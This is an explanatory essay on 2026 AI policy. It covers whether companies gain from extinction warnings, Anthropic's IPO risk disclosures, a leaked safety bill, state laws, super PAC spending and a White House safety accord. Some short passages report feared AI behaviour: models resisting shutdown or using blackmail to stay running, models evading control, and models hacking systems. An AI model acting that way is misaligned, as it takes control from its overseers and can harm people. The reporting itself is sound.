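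Schmidt and his co-authors call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it could discourage both countries from racing to build superintelligence. They also want the United States to keep up, and they recommend making more chips at home and keeping advanced ones away from terrorists and hostile states. Someone can take the contest with China as seriously as Trump does and still think that an all-out race would make the country less safe.

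The deterrent depends on each government knowing what the other is doing, but outsiders cannot easily tell what a data center is being used for, which is also a problem for Amodei's speed limit. A government that misread the signs might attack a harmless project, and an attack on a data center could start a war. These risks cast doubt on the standoff's stability, but they do not make the race any safer. A losing country would have the most reason to interfere if it shared Trump's belief that "Whoever wins AI, WINS."

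### Costs that would not show yet

The strongest remaining support for the competitiveness argument comes from forecasts for the next few years. UBS analysts told Reuters that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data center capacity the United States expects to add in 2028. ABI Research predicts a sharp slowdown in new construction from 2027. It expects most of the 70 gigawatts already under way to go ahead, but sees the greatest risk in another 276 gigawatts still being planned. It also counts more than 500 counties and towns that restricted or banned data centers in 2026.

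Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. According to Cleanview, these states contain 41% of the country's planned capacity. That is the most these pauses could stop, since some will be short or narrow and developers can move. But losing even half that much would far exceed anything opponents have achieved so far.

Fear of extinction would be to blame for such a loss only to the extent that it helped cause the pauses. So far the evidence suggests that they stem mostly from concerns about bills, water and noise. That could change if campaigners for a halt to AI development start opposing data centers to achieve it, as The Progressive has proposed. People who want lower bills may accept a data center that pays for its own power, but those campaigners would not. Most of the governors' pledges apply to projects not yet under construction, so Cleanview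 expects the monthly count of construction starts to be among the first figures to show the effect.

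## Whether AI companies gain by warning about their own products

AI companies might profit from warning about extinction, even if the warnings harm the country. In September 2026 Jensen Huang said that AI leaders who predict catastrophe "must be doing it for ulterior reasons," Hong reports. David Sacks and many critics on the left share this suspicion, but together they make at least three different accusations.

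Critics make three different claims about how AI companies gain by warning about their own products. One is that the warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Another is that they raise a company's valuation, especially just before it sells shares to the public. The third, regulatory capture, is that companies frighten governments into writing rules that keep smaller rivals out. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an advertisement is weak evidence of what a company wants from Congress, and a company that lobbies for rules to hold back its rivals may still have told its investors the truth.

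### Warnings as advertising

Anthropic uses danger in its marketing. In July 2026 it released a commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI, which implied that the technology could kill everyone, according to Landymore (2026) in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. This makes commercial sense for a company that sells itself as careful. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* says Dario Amodei built the brand around safety and transparency. A hospital choosing between two suppliers might well prefer the one that takes risks more seriously. Anthropic therefore probably gains something from its warnings, though more by looking trustworthy than by looking powerful. It would lose that advantage if customers decided that AI was too dangerous to buy from anyone.

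But the founders did not invent the fear to sell a product. Sam Altman had no AI to sell in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Anthropic's founders say in Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* that they left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first. They also agreed to hand control of the board to outside experts with a limited financial stake in the company's success.

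This history cannot show why executives repeat the warnings now. A sincere belief can also be good for business, and people who think AI could end the world are more likely to think an AI company is worth building.

But if talk of extinction reliably sold AI, more companies would use it. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg was asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical and answered "more hysterical," and Huang has dismissed such fears for years. Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In November 2023, six months after he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct."

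### Coxon's shares and Anthropic's listing

Jacob Coxon resigned ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and the timing made people suspicious. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a left-wing opinion piece, reports that many suspect forecasts of AI catastrophe are "cynical, backdoor assurances of AI potency" meant to inflate the share price.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic stock by leaving the company after four months, two months before he would have owned it. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he says in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. (Townhall claims he was there less than two months, but he would have forfeited the shares in that case too.) He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he would profit if his warning made investors think more highly of AI companies in general. But he had also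 accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote its stock.

Evan Hubinger and the Anthropic employees who signed the July letter stayed at the company, so most of them presumably stood to gain or lose money from the listing. Whether they spoke against their own financial interest depends on how investors respond to such warnings.

The warnings did not scare off investors. Anthropic listed on November 19 at $83 a share, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed that day at just over $97. This does not mean the warnings attracted investors, who will pay a great deal for a company whose revenue has grown thirteenfold, regardless of what its staff post on X. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared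 with $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

The offer price also fell short of earlier hopes. It valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting options and similar claims on shares, while people had been discussing $2 trillion in early October, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). AI shares in general had fallen since then, so the shortfall is poor evidence that the warnings lowered the price. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against humanity's, might have lowered it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors would value the stock less for that reason.

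### What Anthropic told investors

The day after Coxon's thread, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was honest, the risk of extinction "better appear on their S-1," the filing in which a company describes itself to investors before going public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him as calling this the best test of whether the company seriously believed in the danger.

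Anthropic's IPO filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The company warned that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, covered all its risks, including those from rockets, in only 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

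Azhar's test is weaker than it sounds. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. If a company leaves out a danger that later hurts the share price, its shareholders may sue. After Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%, the company would have had good reason to list that risk even if its warnings were insincere.

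Parts of the filing are hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statements. On September 12 he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. A draft of the prospectus from the same month described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The draft called the returns on safety work unclear and did not disclose what the company spent on it. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July, a small share given the danger it warns of.

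On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its models for "as long as is necessary" and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Outside shareholders cannot force the founders to hurry, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes, but the need to pay suppliers still puts pressure on the company.

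Amodei has been less blunt about extinction than his company's lawyers. In September, Anderson Cooper asked him on television whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Nate Soares in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Amodei changed the subject, then said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high." Soares counts this against him, but it also counts against the theory that Anthropic profits from fear, since a company that did would be unlikely to pass up a chance to spread it on national television.

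### Open models

Amodei's warnings might lead to some rules that would hurt his competitors. *The real AI doomsday scenario?*, another opinion piece, published in the Washington Examiner, criticizes him for repeatedly warning about open models while seeking a valuation near $1 trillion for a company that competes with them. It calls this "doom trolling," a borrowed phrase, and accuses him of wanting to send open models to "software jail."

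AI companies' warnings match their commercial interests most closely when the warnings are about freely released models. Anthropic charges for access to Claude, and a free model that does nearly as well limits what it can charge. But the safety objection, that nobody can recall such a model after its release, still needs an answer.

Nvidia has the opposite interest. It sells chips to people who run open models, and it now owns Hugging Face, where many of them get those models, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* mentions.

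### Altman before the Senate

Sam Altman used to provide the strongest reason to suspect regulatory capture. In May 2023 he told senators that government intervention would be "critical" as AI grew more powerful, and his "number one" recommendation was a new agency to license the technology (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). OpenAI then had the best-known model in the world, and a license requirement might have protected its position.

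Sam Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and said that requiring government approval before releasing AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. Tech Brew (2025) notes that a different party was in power by then. Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman, has helped fund a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. As in his earlier appearance, Altman presented OpenAI as special, writing in the *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) that it "is not a normal company and never will be."

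If licensing was a plan to shut out rivals, Altman gave up on it quickly. He may have changed his mind about the danger or about China, or he may adjust his message to whoever holds power. In September 2026 he changed position again, endorsing Amodei's call for pacing. Because he has taken three positions in little more than three years, his statements are weak evidence for either side.

### The laws Anthropic backed

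Anthropic supported safety regulation more consistently, though not always fully. In 2024 it asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, a strict California safety bill, and then gave the bill lukewarm support. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic also supported a safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions.

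These laws do not fit the usual charge of regulatory capture, because they spare small companies. In January Huang asked why people were going to governments to "create regulations to suffocate startups," TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and a gloom to stop* reports. But SB 53 exempts start-ups, and Anthropic gave that as a reason to support it. The federal framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and only their models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counts four or five such companies, including Anthropic. Any burden these rules put on Anthropic's largest rivals would fall equally on Anthropic.

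### The leaked bill

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. The draft would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* gives the fullest list of its terms. Several of those terms were weaker than what Anthropic had asked for in June.

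| Subject | Anthropic's position in June | The draft in October |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Leave them in place unless Congress passes something at least as strict as Anthropic's framework | Override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Blocking a model | Let governments block one that poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Let a federal judge block one, at the Commerce Department's request, if the risk is foreseeable and imminent |
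| Size of the harm | Catastrophic | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control |

Quartz (2026) reported the June position on state laws. The October draft would also have barred every other federal agency from suspending a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, companies could have paid their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The evaluators would have had to register with the government but would not have needed a license. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill otherwise "pretty reasonable" but expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

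Safety advocates were angrier than the industry's usual critics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their reactions. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the bill would make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model than it is now, because it took that power from the states and set an "absurdly high bar" for the federal government. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, noted that by Anthropic's own standard from June, a bill this weak should not have overridden state law.

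Some attacks on Anthropic were exaggerated. Zeteo wrote that the company thinks a model "should be permitted to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people." In Anthropic's draft, that threshold determined when the government could use an emergency power to halt a model. It would not have excused a company from paying for smaller harms. Anthropic accurately said it had taken the figure from California law, but California uses it to decide which dangers companies must plan for and disclose. A threshold that is reasonable for those requirements may be much too high for emergency intervention.

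Every frontier developer would have benefited from escaping state rules. The bill's new duties would also have applied to frontier developers, so it is hard to see how it would have kept start-ups out. The bill supports a different accusation, that Anthropic wanted protection from the government. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that the company was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it "at the drop of a hat."

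That fear had some basis. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Even Bullock conceded that someone who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. The clause could therefore protect both Anthropic's revenue and the public. It is still strange in a bill from a company that thinks AI might kill everyone, because a danger that could become irreversible within days leaves little time to persuade a judge.

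Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft was a translation of the June proposals and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to narrow the parts on state law and said the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody used the power. He also pointed to additions, such as letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* accepts that the court provision was a big improvement, but still finds the bill weaker on balance than the FRONTIER Act, which House members had introduced in July.

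Anthropic spent more lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in California over the past year promoting policies that favor data centers, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

### Escaping the laws that exist

Huang also has a suspicion that is almost the reverse of regulatory capture. He told CBS News that the public should not let a "doomsday narrative" relieve AI companies of laws that already apply to them. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes a similar charge in *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem* (2026), arguing that Anthropic wants "the money, power, and glory, but not the liability or jail time."

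They are partly right. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver from competition law so rivals can discuss safety, and Calvin thought the leaked bill would stop state courts from ordering a halt. But Cimino says the bill kept state liability law, which lets injured people sue for damages. Anthropic evidently expects such suits, because it warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

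### What the warnings have cost the companies

Amodei's essay on pacing drew criticism and a lawsuit within days. President Trump accused him of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel,'" according to Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*. On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, making subscriptions less valuable. Their lawyer called the alleged pact "private self-serving agreements," CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. The plaintiffs cite the July letter from employees as a sign that talks had begun months earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026).

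Advocacy groups filed another suit in November, accusing AI developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups cite the company leaders' own warnings. Executives who have said publicly that their products might end humanity will find it difficult to argue in court that they did not know of the risk.

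The Pentagon's ban does not belong on this list because it followed a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's models. The other setbacks show that warning the public is a risky way to make money. They don't prove that nobody hoped to profit from it, since companies often misjudge what a campaign will bring them.

### What a motive can settle

Coxon gave up shares in a company that was soon worth more than a trillion dollars, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. But his sincerity is not evidence of what AI will do by 2030. Geoffrey Hinton was presumably just as sincere when he advised people to stop training radiologists, and he was wrong. OpenAI had good reason to describe the Hugging Face break-in in a way that suited itself, and critics called the disclosure a publicity campaign. But the attack did happen, and Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI did.

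A speaker's motive matters more when nobody can check the claim, such as a 10% chance of extinction, because the listener has to rely on the speaker's judgment. One remedy is to set aside the views of everyone who stands to gain. That excludes Amodei and Altman but leaves the surveys by AI Impacts, in which frontier companies' staff are probably underrepresented.

Critics of the warnings have interests too. Nvidia owns Hugging Face and was one of six companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing, so Huang now profits from the success of a company whose warnings he calls irresponsible. Zeteo uses the charge of hype to argue for nationalizing the industry. But some skeptics, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lack the business interests of Huang and Marc Andreessen and still think people can keep control of AI. Hinton, who left Google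 to speak freely, thinks people may lose control of it.

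## What the dispute has changed in elections and law

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI models. Few voters had thought about warnings of such catastrophes. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

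Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should write any such rules. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, also campaigned against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September because he thought it was too broad and would stifle innovation, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

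Newsom also objected in his veto message that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. It would have imposed strict rules on a large model doing harmless work but none on a small one doing dangerous work. This objection is fair if the main fear is misuse, since a cheap, specialized model might help someone design a pathogen. It is weaker if the main fear is loss of control, because that danger is supposed to come from the most capable systems, which were also the most expensive to train.

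### What the states passed instead

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which mainly makes developers disclose their safety practices. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the one in Illinois.

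| Bill | Outcome | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audits |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
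| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill. It applied to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue and required them to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. The final version covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

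These laws create real but modest obligations. They mostly require companies to publish their plans and report their accidents, so a company with a weak plan could still comply by following it. Illinois goes further and requires audits, one of the duties in the bill Newsom vetoed.

### The attempts to override state laws

President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress want a single national standard to replace the states' AI laws, a change lawyers call preemption. The administration argues that state rules threaten to hold back an industry vital to national security, according to KION, a California television station. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said state laws were "hurting innovation" and that overriding them would be the foundation of any federal bill, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

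Opponents of preemption ask what would replace the state laws. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who helps lead his party's commission on AI, told CNBC that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing." Some state Republicans have also resisted. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that he campaigned against the AI industry's money and won his state senate race in June.

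Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws and failed each time. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, citing national and economic security, according to Gizmodo. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. In 2026 the White House also proposed a national framework that would override them. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the framework as not enacted, so the state laws still bind companies.

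The complaint about conflicting state rules has some merit, since a company that operates nationally must meet the strictest state's rules. Hochul's changes weakened that complaint by making New York's law more like California's.

### Two networks of AI money

The main policy difference between the two largest networks of AI super PACs is over state laws. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used to help friendly candidates in 2024. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's stated mission includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Later in 2025, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates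 who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

The spending and results figures in this table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the fundraising figures come from CNBC.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on state laws | One national standard instead | Keep them unless Congress passes something comprehensive |
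| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Neither network is fully open about its donors. Build American AI, whose head, Nathan Leamer, accused "doomers" of helping Beijing, is Leading the Future's nonprofit arm and does not have to name its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Public First's nonprofit does not name its donors either, though Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic had supplied half of the nonprofit's $80 million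 by September. A spokesman told CNBC that the group could use Anthropic's first $20 million only to educate the public about AI policy. A restricted gift can still free other donors' money for campaigns.

In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described AI safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising. But Public First ended up spending more, partly because some of Leading the Future's donors withdrew. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

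Leading the Future's better record mostly reflects its choice of races. NDTV Profit notes that many of its candidates had safe seats and little record on AI. Both networks put most of their money into primaries. HR NEWS cites an Intercept analysis that found only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

Viewers of the networks' ads could easily have missed the connection to AI. Leading the Future's first ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, praised his support for "American technology investment" that would help defeat China, but did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that by the end of March, AI super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven Texas candidates, using names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and ads that left the technology out. Jobs and Democracy PAC belongs to Public First, so both sides did this.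 They may have thought that voters cared more about other subjects, or that ads about AI would make people ask who had paid for them.

By contrast, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million by early September on ads that mentioned data centers, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). This fits the polls in which people objected to water use and electricity bills more readily than they acted on a fear of extinction.

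A candidate can also benefit from this spending without adopting the donors' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. Donalds came out in favor of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors opposed, and he later won.

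### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The two networks clashed most directly in New York's 12th congressional district, in the middle of Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and once worked for the software company Palantir, entered the Democratic primary there in October 2025 to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future soon chose him as its first target.

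The super PAC attacked Bores on competitiveness. An early ad warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." Joe Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's donors, said Bores wanted to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China," according to Common Dreams. The network also claimed in an ad that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster, were backing Bores, which Popular Information calls inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people in the effective altruist movement, some of whose groups Bankman-Fried had funded before his arrest.

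The attacks made Bores better known. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that he was nowhere near the front of the race when they began. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits and that the backlash lifted him to "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat."

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg puts spending by all the groups that favor AI safety rules at $19 million, more than twice what Leading the Future spent. One of these groups, which belonged to the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million.

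On June 23 he finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had contributed $10 million to support him. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he favored a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies behind the networks that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you."

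Leading the Future's spending may have kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat went to someone with much the same views on AI. The spending may have been meant mainly to influence other politicians. Molly White, who researches the technology industry's political spending, told KERA News that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates."

Bores's primary is weak evidence that money can scare candidates away from regulating AI. His loss after a well-funded attack might worry a legislator with no rich allies, but he gained a national reputation, attracted millions of dollars in support and came close to winning. The fight also set off the protests at OpenAI that cost Leading the Future a $25 million donation. The primary is equally weak evidence that campaigning on AI safety wins elections, since Bores did so with more money behind him and lost.

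### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new House will include Scott Wiener, whose bill SB 1047 Newsom had vetoed, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Public First supported both candidates.

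| Candidate | Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener, Democrat | House, California | Public First, for him | Won |
| Manny Rutinel, Democrat | House, Colorado | Public First, for him | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | House, Florida | Leading the Future, for him in the primary | Won |
| Byron Donalds, Republican | Governor, Florida | Both networks, for him | Won |
| Darline Graham, Republican | Senate, South Carolina | Leading the Future and an allied group, for her | Lost |
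| Laurie Buckhout, Republican | House, North Carolina | Leading the Future, for her | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican | House, Montana | Leading the Future for him, Guardrails Alliance against him | Lost |

Guardrails Alliance is a smaller super PAC that Democratic organizers started in June with backing from union members and AI safety researchers. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and supported the challenger who defeated him. Public First had more success backing Democrats than Republicans, several of whom lost.

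Graham's defeat was the industry's most expensive. Leading the Future and its ally spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, who still lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, ran on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used anger about data centers to beat Republican incumbents.

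Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that in NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. But in the June poll of registered voters, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. In another survey from before the summer, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than that of any other issue.

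Concern probably grew after the break-ins and Jacob Coxon's warning, but the questions also measured different things. A voter could call many issues a major factor but name only two as top issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about an electricity bill counted the same as one who feared extinction.

Democrats gained almost everywhere, and a president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, so some candidates who ran against the AI industry would have won anyway. To isolate the effect of AI as an issue, researchers would have to compare these candidates with similar Democrats who hardly mentioned AI. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

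There is better evidence that the race with China was a poor campaign theme. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist with technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where Republicans needed it to. She had nothing obvious to gain by saying so. Polls before the election also showed that most voters would accept slower progress for the sake of safety.

Talk of extinction reached the campaign. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat who won easily, said in his victory speech that technology executives were building bunkers while warning that their own product risked human extinction. He was using the executives' warning to attack them, and voters could cheer the line without believing that AI might cause extinction.

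### The White House accord

While Trump was calling the warnings a hoax, his administration was preparing an agreement with the companies. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord brought together the main donors on both sides of the super PAC fight. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

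The accord commits each company to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee. The controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects that wording to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, so the summer's break-ins seem to have shaped the text more than fear of extinction did.

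Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no enforcement mechanism and does not cover the rest of the industry. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as saying that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

On December 3 the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31. They "will aim to" hold their first board reviews by that date too. Unlike in September, anyone can now check whether a company has missed a deadline. If the companies meet these deadlines,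 they will have outside auditors at least a year before Illinois requires them. But Illinois can enforce its law, while the White House has announced no penalty for a company that hires a lenient auditor or ignores a strict one.

The accord followed a similar voluntary plan from June, when Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed signing a similar order because he feared it would weaken the country's technological lead, according to Fortune (2026). Also in June, the government used its existing national security powers to force two Anthropic models offline. It could already compel a company to act without the accord, but it chose not to make the new commitments compulsory.

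Two other federal efforts might lead to obligations. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of several AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wants to enforce existing law and has warned companies against using safety fears to win rules that keep competitors out. Unlike the accord, the investigation is compulsory, though it may end without a penalty.

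### The Sanders bill and the new Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who leads the House's progressive caucus, have proposed the strictest bill. They announced it on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The subject was already on front pages when the two unveiled the bill on September 23.

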